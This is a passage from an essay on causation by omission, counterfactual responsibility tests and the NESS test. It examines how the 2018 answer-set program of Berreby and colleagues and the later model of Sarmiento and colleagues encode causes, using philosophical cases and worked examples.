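The problem also affects harms that never happen. In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) observes that if omissions cause whatever depends on them, her failure to shoot Maite was a cause of Maite drinking her coffee in Mexico City. In the 2018 model, anyone who stands near Maite with a loaded gun and does not fire prevents her death, so a principle that gave credit for preventing deaths would credit every armed person for each murder they did not commit.

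One reply is to accept all these causes and distinguish among them afterwards. The philosopher David Lewis took roughly this view. He held that an omission causes an effect if the effect depends on it, and that we leave most such causes unmentioned because they are irrelevant to the conversation. McGrath answers that Alice, if asked, would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death, rather than merely leave him unmentioned.

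That is a good objection to Lewis's account of what people say and believe, but a program does not have to copy ordinary speech. It can list every neighbour as a cause and then apply a separate rule about duties to single out Barry, because of his promise. This leaves the causal rules unchanged and keeps the causal inquiry factual in Wright's sense. However, every ethical principle then needs a condition about duties, because under a rule that only forbids causing harm, every neighbour would have done wrong.

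### Making norms part of causation

McGrath wants causal findings to match common sense, so she looks for what separates Barry from the others. She first considers whether the cause is the omission of whichever action came closest to happening. This fails for Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water plants so that he can watch them die. He was never likely to water Alice's plant, yet his failure to water it killed it. Moral duty is too narrow a test, since an alarm clock's failure to ring can be a cause even though clocks have no duties. Similarly, a hit man had no moral duty to shoot Mr Big, but his not shooting was a cause of Mr Big's boarding a plane. Reasonable expectation fails too, because Larry could plant evidence that innocent Iris would water the plant. It would then be reasonable to expect her to water it, but her not doing so would not be a cause of its death.

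McGrath explains causation by omission in terms of what is *normal*, meaning what is supposed to happen. An omission causes an event if the omitted action would have prevented it and would have been the normal way to prevent it by at least one standard in force. The omission also causes whatever follows from that event. Standards can come from promises, an alarm clock's design, the biology of the heart or a person's own habits. Larry's watering the plant would have been normal by the standard of promising, though not by the standard of his past conduct.

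Beebee thinks a criterion of this kind describes well how we talk about causes but cannot describe causation itself, because causal facts would then vary with our norms. She imagines Flora, who waters her neighbour's orchids for thirty days and then stops, as she does with all her favours after about a month. Beebee sees no principled way to decide whether Flora's stopping is abnormal. McGrath could reply that breaching the standard set by the thirty days is enough to make it abnormal. But if any regularity can set a standard, many omissions will breach one, and the list of causes grows again.

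Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, offer a formal framework that can represent each side of this dispute. In their example, a neighbour does not water some flowers in hot weather and they die. They use a structural causal model with one equation:

$$D = H \times (1 - W)$$

Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if the flowers die. Here H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. The flowers would have lived in cool weather or with water, so the equation for D treats the heat and the omission alike. Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. A factor counts as a cause only if some world that demonstrates its effect on the outcome is at least as normal as the actual world. For the omission, the relevant world is the hot one in which the neighbour waters the flowers.

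| View of omissions | Ranking of the world with watering | Result for the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Less normal than what happened | Not a cause |
| Causes of a secondary kind | At least as normal as what happened, but less normal than the world with cool weather | A weaker cause than the heat |
| Full causes | About as normal as the world with cool weather | About as good a cause as the heat |
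| Causes only if they breach a norm | Depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water | A cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water |

Halpern and Hitchcock attribute the first view to Beebee and Moore and the last to McGrath. The first row matches Beebee's conclusion that omissions are not causes, but she does not base that conclusion on inaction being normal.

To add a norm to the 2018 model, a programmer could require a further fact before an omission enters the causal trace:

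```
r(causes,omit(D,X),T,F) :- occurs(omit(D,X),T), effect(omit(D,X),F),
                           holds(F,T+1), expected(D,X).
```

The general rule for causing would then have to apply only to actions and automatic events. The predicate `expected` means that D was supposed to do X. Barry's promise would make this true of him but not of the other neighbours, who would no longer count as causes.

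A condition like `expected` would make the causal inquiry depend on norms. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the equations describe something objective, but that a finding of actual causation serves to assign responsibility and may properly depend on norms. Sarmiento and colleagues, by contrast, describe their definition of causation as factual and independent of policy choices, which it would no longer be if it included such a condition. The condition would also restrict which norms a program could use. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that nobody can tell whether a person has broken the norm "don't cause problems" before deciding what that person caused. The norms behind `expected` must therefore be more specific, such as "keep your promises".

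### Denying that omissions cause anything

Beebee takes the other side of the dilemma, holding that causation relates events and that omissions are not events, so neither Flora nor anyone else caused the orchids' death by not watering them. On her view, the orchids still died *because* Flora failed to water them, since an explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming a cause. In this case, the information is that the history included no watering by Flora and that things would have gone differently if it had. The same holds for everyone else who did not water the orchids, but those explanations are useless to someone who wants to know whom to blame.

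In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe reaches a similar position from physics. He calls omissions "quasi-causation" and insists on separating them from genuine causation. *Absence and Abnormality* explains that views like his require a transfer of energy or some other conserved quantity, and an absence transfers nothing to a withered plant.

Adopting this reply in the 2018 model means deleting the two rules that give omissions their effects. Dana's omission would still occur, but the trace would not connect it to the drowning. A programmer could restore the connection under another name, such as `explains`. The causal inquiry would stay free of norms, but it would no longer supply everything needed to judge responsibility, because Dana would have to be held responsible under an ethical principle that covers deaths she did not cause.

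McGrath objects that responsibility seems linked to causation, since Barry is responsible and Carlos is not, apparently because only Barry's omission was a cause. Her objection assumes this link, which Beebee rejects, and there may be reason to reject it. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, argues that lawyers who count omissions as causes need to explain more fully why the law should not treat omissions as a separate ground of responsibility for results.

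I think a program should list all the omissions and then filter them by duty. Whether the list uses the word `causes` or `explains` matters little after that, as long as the principles distinguish omissions from actions.

### Is it worse to push than to stand by?

Even if Eli and Dana both caused the child's death, most people would say that what Eli did was worse. McGrath gives a milder example, in which it is far worse to pinch your little brother than to let somebody else pinch him. One argument for a moral difference is that anyone can avoid drowning people by keeping still, whereas a duty to save everyone in danger could take up a whole life.

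Opponents reply that such cases also differ in effort and intention. Rescuing someone usually takes more effort than refraining from harm, and people who stand by seldom want the victim to die. If Dana could have saved the child with no effort and stayed on the bank because she wanted him dead, it is much less clear that Eli was worse. The main question is whether any difference remains when effort and intention are equal.

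Berreby and colleagues note that if the difference between acting and omitting is real, two choices with identical outcomes may deserve different verdicts, contrary to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. They take no side. Eli and Dana stand in the same relation to the drowning, but one entry in the trace begins with `act` and the other with `omit`. A principle that treats harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions can use these labels, while a consequentialist principle can ignore them.

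The programmer still has to decide whether to label something an action or an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or merely not breathing. Medical cases raise the same question with more at stake. Ending treatment is an action if a ventilator runs until a doctor switches it off, but an omission if it stops unless she presses a button every hour. A principle that treats harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions would therefore lead to different judgments of her in the two cases.

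## Scenario-based causation: testing the alternatives

The causal trace shows that Eli's push and Dana's failure to rescue both caused the child's drowning, but not whether the child would have lived if either of them had chosen otherwise. Berreby and colleagues call event-based causation "blind" because it leaves out the circumstances around the causal chain. Their example is the assisted suicide of a terminally ill patient. The illness is not part of the chain from the act to the death, yet most people judge the act less harshly because the patient would have died anyway.

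They therefore add four tests that compare the actual scenario with others. The program runs them only on pairs of events that the causal trace already links. The earlier event must also be an action or an omission, because responsibility concerns choices. A failed test does not remove the link, so in the room with the timer, Ana's press remains a cause of the fire.

### Four questions about a cause

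The choice under test is the affector, φ, which occurs at time t in the actual scenario σ. The event at the end of the chain is the outcome, ψ. An overline means "not". The definitions use these sets of scenarios:

- $\Sigma_{\sigma\to t,\varphi}$ contains every scenario that has the same performed actions as σ before t and includes φ at t.
- $\Sigma_{\sigma\to t,\overline{\varphi}}$ contains every scenario that has the same performed actions before t but lacks φ at t.
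- $\Sigma_{t+}(\psi)$ contains every scenario in which ψ occurs at t or later, and $\Sigma_{t+}(\overline{\psi})$ every scenario in which it does not.

One member of the set without φ, written $ov(\sigma,\varphi,t)$, is the scenario that results from reversing φ and keeping every other performed action that is still possible.

| Property | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual validity | ψ fails if φ alone is reversed | $ov(\sigma,\varphi,t)\in\Sigma_{t+}(\overline{\psi})$ |
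| Cruciality | without φ, nothing anyone did could have led to ψ | $\Sigma_{\sigma\to t,\overline{\varphi}}\cap\Sigma_{t+}(\psi)=\varnothing$ |
| Extrinsic necessity | without φ, ψ would occur whatever anyone did | $\Sigma_{\sigma\to t,\overline{\varphi}}\cap\Sigma_{t+}(\overline{\psi})=\varnothing$ |
| Elicited necessity | after φ, ψ occurs whatever anyone does | $\Sigma_{\sigma\to t,\varphi}\cap\Sigma_{t+}(\overline{\psi})=\varnothing$ |

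In the last three rows, the empty set means that there is no counterexample. The program works in the same way. Shortened, and for causing only, its rules run:

```
notCrucial(I,E)       :- r(causes,I,T,E), laterSim(exc,I,S), canArise(S,E).
notNecessary(exc,I,E) :- r(causes,I,T,E), laterSim(exc,I,S), not canArise(S,E).
notNecessary(inc,I,E) :- r(causes,I,T,E), laterSim(inc,I,S), not canArise(S,E).
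```

Here I is the affector and E is the outcome. The predicate `laterSim` selects scenarios with the same history as the actual one, excluding the affector (`exc`) or including it (`inc`). For an automatic event, `canArise` means that the event occurs in scenario S. So an affector is not crucial if the outcome occurs in some scenario without it. If the program finds no such scenario, it classifies the affector as crucial.

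Berreby and colleagues illustrate their formulas with examples. In one, a jaywalker steps onto a highway and a car hits him. If that car had missed him, another would necessarily have hit him, so the collision was extrinsically necessary. In another, a cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen, and a fire starts. Lighting the oven made the fire necessary. If the cook had instead expected the next baker to turn the oven off, and the baker failed to show up, lighting the oven would not have made the fire necessary.

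When an event prevents another, the outcome tested is the absence of the prevented event. For example, a driver's braking is counterfactually valid as the prevention of a collision if the collision would have happened had she not braked.

Berreby and colleagues suggest that validity, cruciality and elicited necessity tend to increase an agent's responsibility and that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce it. They leave the exact effect to whoever writes the ethical principles.

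### How the program builds the alternatives

The actual scenario, s0, is the root of a tree. For each choice in s0, the program creates a child scenario in which it reverses that choice. If the agent acted in s0, she now omits the action, and if she omitted it, she now performs it. The following rule, rearranged and with clearer variable names, settles everybody's other actions:

```
performs(Child,A,T) :- performs(Parent,A,T), complete(Child,A,T),
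                     emanates(Parent,Child,R), T!=R.
```

Here A is an action, T is its time and R is the time of the reversed choice. Agents repeat all their other actions from the parent in the child at the same times, as long as the preconditions still hold. If the reversal makes a new action possible, nobody performs it. Berreby and colleagues explain that a new decision would be "an external addition", so they treat omission as the default.

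The test for counterfactual validity needs only this one child. For the other tests, the program also reverses later choices in each child, then in each grandchild, until no options remain. Each scenario's name lists the times of the reversed choices. In s2 the choice at time 2 is reversed, and in s24 the choice at time 4 is reversed too. Since only one choice is possible at a time and each reversal comes later than the previous one, no two combinations share a name.

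The tree can grow quickly. If *n* people each face one yes-or-no choice in turn, and no choice closes off another, there are 2ⁿ scenarios, or 1,024 for ten people and over a million for twenty. Running the tests only on linked pairs requires fewer comparisons, but the program still has to build all the scenarios.

The printed naming rule extends only names up to 99, so no scenario can contain more than three reversals, and the names stop being unique once times reach two digits. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia explain in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* that in ASP, `not B` holds whenever B is absent from the answer set. So if the only counterexample to cruciality takes four reversals, the program never builds it and reports the affector as crucial.

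### Paul and the car wreck

Berreby and colleagues illustrate the tree with the example of Paul, who finds an injured driver in a wrecked car. Paul gives first aid at time 1, takes the driver to safety at time 2 and calls for help at time 3, and the driver recovers fully. Paul can move the driver only after giving first aid, and can call only after doing both. If he does not call, the driver recovers partially, and Paul can then help the driver with muscle rehabilitation, which leads to a full recovery.

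They list the scenarios in the tree but do not print an encoding or the test results. The encoding below produces the same tree but is not theirs.

| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aid* | action | alive | aided |
| *safety* | action | alive, aided | safe |
| *call* | action | aided, safe, no partial recovery | treated |
| *rehab* | action | partial recovery | treated |
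| *partial recovery* | automatic | aided, safe, not treated | partial recovery |
| *full recovery* | automatic | aided, safe, treated | full recovery |

Every event also requires that its effect does not hold yet. If Paul omits first aid, or gives it but leaves the driver in the wreck, the driver dies one step later. Paul's chance to act always has priority over the automatic event that would end it, so the partial recovery waits until he has decided whether to call. The clock stops at time 6, so he has only one chance to help with rehabilitation.

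| Scenario | What Paul does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | *aid*, *safety*, *call* | full recovery at time 4 |
| s1 | omits *aid* | death |
| s2 | *aid*, omits *safety* | death |
| s3 | *aid*, *safety*, omits *call*, omits *rehab* | partial recovery |
| s35 | *aid*, *safety*, omits *call*, performs *rehab* | full recovery at time 6 |

All three of Paul's actions in s0 caused the full recovery, because each supplied one of its preconditions. We can therefore test all three.

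The driver dies in s1, the only scenario without first aid. First aid is therefore counterfactually valid and crucial, and the recovery was not extrinsically necessary. Four scenarios include first aid, but the driver does not fully recover in s2 and s3, so first aid did not make the recovery necessary.

To test the call, the program considers only scenarios in which Paul has already given first aid and moved the driver. Reversing the call leads to s3, where rehabilitation becomes possible. Paul does not perform it there because he did not perform it in s0, so the driver does not fully recover and the call is counterfactually valid. The call is not crucial, because the driver also recovers fully without it in s35. The call made the recovery necessary, because s0 is the only scenario with this history that includes the call.

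| Affector | Counterfactually valid | Crucial | Recovery extrinsically necessary | Makes recovery necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aid* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *safety* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *call* | yes | no | no | yes |

These results depend on when Paul acts. If s35 is what happened, rehabilitation is crucial, even though it serves the same purpose as the call, because the time for calling has passed and no substitute is left.

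They also depend on a seemingly harmless encoding decision. If full recovery required only treatment, Paul's first aid would have *enabled* his later actions but would have no causal link to the recovery, because the chain rule does not pass through a volition. The program would never test first aid against the recovery, even though the driver would have died without it.

Another weakness is that the child scenario keeps both the actions and their times. Suppose the car carries an emergency kit that automatically gives first aid at time 2 if nobody has done so. If Paul had not given first aid, he could still have moved the driver at time 3. But the child scenario keeps the move at time 2, as in s0, when the driver is not yet ready, and Paul cannot perform it one step later in the program. The driver therefore dies in the child scenario, and Paul's first aid counts as having made the difference.

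### Which results can occur together

Cruciality implies counterfactual validity, and counterfactual validity excludes extrinsic necessity. The proof takes three steps:

1. The child scenario $ov(\sigma,\varphi,t)$ has the same history as σ and lacks φ, so it belongs to $\Sigma_{\sigma\to t,\overline{\varphi}}$.
2. If φ is crucial, ψ does not occur in any scenario in that set. It therefore does not occur in the child, so φ is counterfactually valid.
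3. If φ is counterfactually valid, ψ does not occur in the child. At least one scenario in the set therefore lacks ψ, so ψ is not extrinsically necessary.

Three yes-or-no properties could combine in eight ways, but these implications leave only four. All four can arise when Marco, a member of a criminal gang, shoots a man dead, depending only on what else could have killed the man.

| What else could have killed him | Counterfactually valid | Crucial | Death extrinsically necessary |
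|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | no |
| Nico stands ready, but puts his gun away after Marco fires | yes | no | no |
| Nico fires at the body a moment later | no | no | no |
| A bomb that nobody can defuse is about to go off | no | no | yes |

Elicited necessity concerns only scenarios that include the affector, so it can occur with any of these combinations. If nobody can save the man after Marco's shot, the shot makes his death necessary in every row.

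### When several people could have helped

Berreby and colleagues want cruciality to show how widely blame should spread. In one of their cases, only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early. In another, any of his relatives could have. They write that the relatives might share the blame if they all failed him, whereas the doctor would have to bear it alone.

Their definition does not separate these cases when nobody helped. The affector is then an omission, and the outcome is the man's addiction. In every scenario in which a given relative steps in, the man stops using drugs, whatever the others do, so that relative's omission is crucial to the addiction. The same is true of every other relative and of the doctor. To find the difference, the program would have to start from a scenario in which somebody did help and check whether another person could have replaced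 the helper.

In *If not me, then who?*, the psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) call a contribution pivotal if, looking back, it made the difference, and critical to the degree that it was important before anyone acted. Every bystander at an emergency is pivotal, because any of them could have changed the outcome. But as the number of bystanders grows, each becomes less critical and feels less responsible. In *Making a positive difference*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) find that people's judgments of how critical a group member is are closely linked to responsibility. The abstract of the 2018 paper uses "criticality" for its own test, but for omissions the test measures something closer to being pivotal.

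### Necessity before and after the choice

Extrinsic and elicited necessity combine in four ways. Suppose a surgeon operates, the wound bleeds, and the patient dies.

| Without the operation, death was | After the operation, death was | Effect on the surgeon's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| avoidable | avoidable | neutral |
| certain | certain | reduced |
| avoidable | certain | increased |
| certain | avoidable | open to debate |

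In the first row, the patient might have lived without surgery, and a transfusion could still have saved him after it. In the second, his disease was fatal and nobody could have stopped the bleeding. The third row is the worst for the surgeon, who turned an avoidable death into a certain one. Berreby and colleagues use this pairing to reproduce a definition of active responsibility by the logician Emiliano Lorini and others. In the last row, the disease would certainly have killed the patient, and the operation gave him a chance that was lost because nobody ordered a transfusion. The operation is still part of the chain that led to his death, but Berreby and colleagues observe that such a choice may be better understood as an attempt to avoid the outcome.

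The last row is a good reason to use both tests. The causal trace contains the same link from operation to death in all four rows, and the but-for test gives the same answer in the second and fourth rows if nobody acts to save the patient.

However, elicited necessity is biased towards whoever had the last chance to intervene. Eli's push did not make the child's drowning necessary, because Dana could still have rescued him, but Dana's omission did, because no chance of rescue remained. If elicited necessity increases responsibility, it increases Dana's and not Eli's, although most people would judge Eli more harshly. A principle that uses elicited necessity needs to offset this bias, for example by weighting harmful actions more heavily than harmful omissions.

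Extrinsic necessity also depends on how long a period the model covers. An outcome counts as occurring if it occurs at any time from t onwards. If the model covers two hundred years, every murder victim would have died anyway, so every such death is extrinsically necessary and no murder is counterfactually valid. The programmer can avoid this by specifying the outcome more narrowly, for example as death within the week. But if a terminally ill patient has three months to live, the choice between a week and a year determines whether the excuse applies to the person who helped him die.

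### "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have"

Berreby and colleagues discuss this excuse under extrinsic necessity, using the example of a gang member who commits a murder that his boss organised and argues that another member would have done it if he had refused. They think it would still be right to condemn him for murder, and conclude that necessity does not always remove responsibility.

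Under their definitions, though, the excuse usually fails earlier. The death is extrinsically necessary only if it occurs in *every* scenario without Marco's shot, and in a scenario where Nico also refuses, the man lives. Likewise, in another of their examples, somebody pockets money from the floor and says that the next person would have taken it, but the next person could have left it there. Other people's free choices, however predictable, almost never make an outcome extrinsically necessary. The test fits the highway example better, provided that the next driver could not have braked in time.

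This is a sensible result for Marco, who should not be able to excuse himself by pointing to a colleague who was free to refuse. Counterfactual validity treats him less consistently. If Nico puts his gun away, Marco's shot is valid, because Nico did not fire in the actual scenario and therefore does not fire in the child. If Nico fires at the body, he also fires in the child, where he kills the man, so Marco's shot is not valid. Marco did the same thing in both cases, and it would be strange if a decision Nico made after the victim was dead reduced Marco's responsibility.

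Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even though their contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome. The 2018 program can accommodate this because Marco remains a cause regardless of the test results. It could not if a programmer added a principle restricting blame to counterfactually valid causes.

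Berreby and colleagues add that we may want to indict the boss as well, but their program is poorly equipped for this. If Marco could shoot only after receiving the order, the order enabled the shot, but the program records no relation between the order and the death. It can therefore test the order only against the shot. For volitions, `canArise` is true whenever the agent faces the choice, even if he refuses, so the program classifies the order as having made Marco's shot necessary. By the written definition it did not, because the order only forced Marco to choose whether to shoot, and he could have refused.

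Finding no causal link between the boss and the death also conflicts with how people judge such cases. In three experiments, *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and more still if the influencers know about their potential impact.

### The nearest world and unlikely choices

Philosophers have often analysed counterfactuals in terms of the nearest possible world. On this view, "if Marco had not fired, the man would have lived" is true if the man lives in the world that is most like ours except that Marco does not fire. Nobody has given a fully satisfactory account of what makes one world nearer than another. Berreby and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the child scenario as the nearest world.

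This makes the test easy to compute, but the child is sometimes not what we would expect to happen. If Nico has killed on the boss's orders ten times before, we would naturally guess that he would have fired if Marco had refused, yet the program assumes that he would do nothing. Because the program makes the same assumption in every case, the programmer does not have to predict anybody's behaviour. However, the assumption is a poor guide to what would really have happened when another agent was determined to act.

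Cruciality and both kinds of necessity avoid this problem by including every choice, but they give unlikely choices the same weight as likely ones. If nobody can get into the kitchen, the cook makes the fire necessary by lighting the oven. If the model also includes a burglar who could break in and turn the oven off, lighting it no longer makes the fire necessary, even if the chance of that happening is one in a million. The result can therefore depend on whether the programmer thought to include a single far-fetched possibility.

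Wu and Gerstenberg take likelihood into account. They told participants about villages where one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor together build a ship. Each village also has other craftspeople who might have stepped in. If replacement *i* would have been available with probability $p_i$, the probability that at least one could have taken over is:

$$\text{replaceability} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

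In the first experiment, 50 people rated the responsibility of each craftsperson on a scale from 0 to 100, with between zero and three possible replacements for each role. The more replacements there were, the lower the ratings. The model fit best when it assumed that each replacement had a 0.4 chance of being available. With that value, it predicts a rating of about 88 for someone with no replacement, 77 with one and 66 with three. It fit the judgments of 32 participants better than a model in which all contributors are equally responsible, but the equal model was better for the other 18. A second experiment showed that people's judgments also depend on how likely the replacements were to be available.

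Another 50 participants judged gears in a machine instead of people, with similar results. A published correction states that, contrary to the original report, participants were not randomly assigned to judge people or gears. This weakens the comparison between the two groups, but not the evidence for the effect of replacements within each group.

The formula helps to show that the 2018 tests don't distinguish between intermediate degrees of replaceability. A craftsperson is crucial if replaceability is 0, since nobody else could have done the job. The ship is extrinsically necessary if replaceability is 1, because a replacement was certain. For any value in between, each test gives the same answer whether the chance of a replacement was 1% or 99%. Counterfactual validity treats all these intermediate cases as if no replacement would have come forward.

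A programmer could attach probabilities to the scenarios, but it is doubtful that responsibility for *harm* should depend on them. Wu and Gerstenberg tested only successful outcomes, though they expect that people who are easier to replace would also be blamed less. They cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people agreed to have a mouse killed for money when they decided by trading in a market, where they could tell themselves that someone else would make the trade if they did not. Replaceability makes people feel less responsible, but this does not show that they are less responsible.

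A related proposal, the counterfactual potency model, multiplies the likelihood that a person could have acted differently by the likelihood that this would have changed the outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg illustrate it with Mr Jones, who hits a pedestrian while speeding. If he always speeds, it is hard to imagine him driving slowly, so the model assigns him less responsibility than a normally careful driver. This would be a bad rule for a program because it lets bad habits reduce a person's responsibility, though it may describe how some people judge. Weighting Marco's case by replaceability has a similar effect, since he becomes less responsible for the murder if his colleagues are more ruthless.

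## Harms with more than one sufficient cause

When Nico fires at the man a moment after Marco does, the death has a second sufficient cause, and the test for counterfactual validity no longer shows who killed the man. Berreby and colleagues leave preemption and overdetermination to future work, but they explain why both matter for blame. If one agent makes a harm unavoidable and another agent's choice would also have been enough to cause it, the two may share responsibility. If the same agent supplied both causes, as when a poisoner gives his victim two poisons, his responsibility is not reduced.

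They do not say what stops their program from handling these cases. The rules they printed suggest an answer.

### What the 2018 rules leave out

Under the rule that links events to fluents, an event causes a fluent if the fluent is among the event's effects and holds at the next moment, whether or not it held before. If a second factory discharges waste into a lake that is already polluted, its discharge therefore counts as a cause of the pollution and, by the chain rule, can also count as a cause of later harm from it. This means the rule cannot be used to recognise the many cases of preemption in which a later event would have produced a condition that already holds.

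Berreby and colleagues assume in a parenthesis "well defined actions that do not make true what is already true". A programmer can satisfy this for the action of switching on a light by requiring that the light is off. This is harder for an event with several effects. Suppose a factory produces medicine and wastewater together. If there is already some wastewater, a precondition that there is none also stops the factory from producing medicine.

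The chain rule has a similar fault. As the case of Ana and Ben showed, it does not require a condition to last from the event to the harm.

Simultaneous causes raise a different problem, because the scenario tests handle them incorrectly. The program generates scenarios with at most one action at each moment, but the causal rules have no such limit, so a programmer could enter by hand that Karim and Lena both fire at time 1. The causal trace would correctly show both shots causing the death. But a child scenario drops every parent action that happened at the same time as the reversed choice, so it would lack both shots. The man would live, and the program would report each shot as counterfactually valid. By the written definition neither shot is, since the other would have killed him anyway.

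The 2018 rules therefore trace duplicative causes correctly, but they cannot test those causes individually and can wrongly classify a preempted event as a cause.

### The NESS test before it became a program

Wright's NESS test belongs to a family of regularity theories of causation, which go back to Hume's idea that events like the cause are always followed by events like the effect. John Stuart Mill added in 1843 that an effect usually follows from a whole set of conditions, and that several sets may each be enough to produce it. Mill considered the whole set to be the cause, whereas J. L. Mackie treated each element of the set as a cause. Wright built on Mackie and on Hart and Honoré, who, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, had already developed a largely identical test.

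NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if some set of conditions that were actually met was sufficient for the harm with it but not without it, even if the harm would have happened anyway. Wright calls this weak necessity, in contrast to the strong necessity of the but-for test.

When Karim and Lena fire together, one sufficient set contains Karim's shot, the man's presence in its path and the absence of anything to stop the bullet. Without Karim's shot, the rest of that set would not be enough. Lena's shot is necessary to a second set in the same way, so both shots are causes. If Karim's bullet kills the man first, Lena's set is incomplete because the man is no longer alive when her bullet reaches him. Her shot is then not a cause, because the conditions in a sufficient set must *actually* have been met.

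Wright requires a set of conditions to be causally sufficient for an effect, meaning that it must fulfil every condition on the "if" side of a causal law. Logical sufficiency is not enough, because it can also run from effect to cause. If a village's water plant can fail only when the lake is polluted, then the plant's failure is logically sufficient for the pollution, even though it did not cause it. An action language already runs from cause to effect, since its events lead to their effects and never the other way round.

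Critics have faulted the test for relying on logic. Sarmiento and colleagues reply that a weak formalism is no reason to give up the idea. They point to earlier formal versions by Alexander Bochman and by Sander Beckers, who used structural causal models.

### The test in an action language

Sarmiento and colleagues allow any number of events to occur at the same moment. They also give each event a triggering condition, which may contain "or" as well as "and". For an automatic event, the triggering condition is the same as the event's preconditions, while for an action it also includes the agent's choice.

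Their definition starts from a statement ψ that is true at some time $t_\psi$, and looks for the events that made it true. $S(t)$ is the actual state at time t, and $S(t) \triangleright C$ is the state that would follow if only the events in C occurred at that moment. C is a sufficient set of direct NESS-causes of ψ if there is a set of fluents and negated fluents W, called the backing, that meets these conditions:

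1. **Minimal sufficiency.** W guarantees ψ, and no smaller part of W does.
2. **Weak necessity.** W divides into parts $W_1,\dots,W_k$, which became true at different times. For each part, the events of C at the relevant time $t_i$ were enough to make it true, and no smaller selection of them was: $S(t_i)\triangleright C(t_i)\models W_i$, but $S(t_i)\triangleright C'\not\models W_i$ for every $C'\subset C(t_i)$.
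3. **Persistence.** Each part stayed true from then on: $S(t)\models W_i$ for every t with $t_i<t\leq t_\psi$.
4. **Nothing extra.** C contains only the events that the second condition uses.

An event is a direct NESS-cause of ψ if it belongs to at least one such set.

The second condition adds the missing check that $W_i$ did not already hold at $t_i$. If it did, the empty set, which is one of the smaller selections, would have been enough, so the condition would fail. The third condition excludes Ana's press because the light did not stay on between her press and the fire, so only Ben's press qualifies.

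The second condition also handles simultaneous events. If Karim's shot and Lena's shot each make "the man has a fatal wound" true at the same moment, the set containing only Karim's shot is minimal, and so is the set containing only Lena's, but the set containing both is not. Each shot belongs to a sufficient set and is therefore a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that a statement can have several such sets even with the same backing, and observe that this can happen only because their language allows simultaneous events.

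The definition still contains a counterfactual, because it depends on what would have followed from fewer events. This counterfactual covers a single step and is consistent with the causal laws, whereas interventions in the Halpern–Pearl definition can hold a variable at a value that the laws rule out.

The two repairs take up little space in ASP. Rewritten in the notation of the 2018 rules, they amount to this:

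```
changes(E,F,T)   :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), not holds(F,T).
direct(E,T,F,T+1) :- changes(E,F,T).
direct(E,T,F,N+1) :- direct(E,T,F,N), holds(F,N+1).
```

`direct(E,T,F,N)` means that event E, which occurred at time T, is a direct NESS-cause of F being true at time N. F stands for a fluent or its negation. The condition `not holds(F,T)` at the end of the first rule ensures that an event counts as a cause only of what it changed. The third rule extends the causal link one time step at a time while F remains true, so the link ends if F stops being true even once.

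### Back to the decisions

The direct causes of a harm are often automatic events, which are of little use in judging conduct. The program therefore traces what caused each automatic event. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) reuses the definition and states this step as a rule. If an event at time $t_2$ is a direct NESS-cause of ψ at $t_3$, and an earlier event is an actual cause of the event at $t_2$, then the earlier event is a NESS-cause of ψ. One event is an actual cause of another if it is a NESS-cause of the second event's triggering condition.

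In effect, the program starts with a sufficient set and repeatedly replaces an automatic event in it with a sufficient set of causes of that event's triggering condition. It stops at actions, because an action also needs the agent's choice. If only actions remain, Sarmiento and colleagues call the result a set of decisional causes. Some chains instead end in a condition that held from the start, which the program records as the effect of a placeholder event at time −1.

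Because the chain stops at actions, it does not connect John's telling Pat where Sam is to Sam's injury. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that enabling could be defined by using an action's preconditions in place of its triggering condition, but leave this to later work. The repair also loses some of what the 2018 model covered. In his 2023 talk, Bourgne lists prevention and omissions among the features still to be added. The program can identify both of two simultaneous fatal shots as causes of a death, but it cannot identify Dana's letting the child drown as a cause of the child's death.

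### Two factories and a lake

Sarmiento and colleagues test the definition on a case of pollution. One factory makes connected speakers and another makes medicine. The speaker factory's wastewater goes straight into a lake. The medicine factory's wastewater passes through a treatment plant, which is out of service. Either discharge is enough to push the lake's pollution over a threshold, at which point the plant that supplies a village with drinking water breaks down. The triggering condition for a discharge is

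$$w_s \lor (w_m \land t_{os})$$

where $w_s$ is wastewater from the speaker factory, $w_m$ is wastewater from the medicine factory and $t_{os}$ means that the treatment plant is out of service.

In one version both factories start production together. In the other the speaker factory starts first.

| Time | Starting together | Starting in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both factories start | The speaker factory starts |
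| 1 | Wastewater from both is discharged | The speaker factory's wastewater is discharged; the medicine factory starts |
| 2 | The lake is over the threshold; the water plant breaks down | The same, while the medicine factory's wastewater joins the discharge |
| 3 | The village has no drinking water | The village has no drinking water |

The but-for test clears both factories in both versions. If either had not started production, the other would have polluted the lake.

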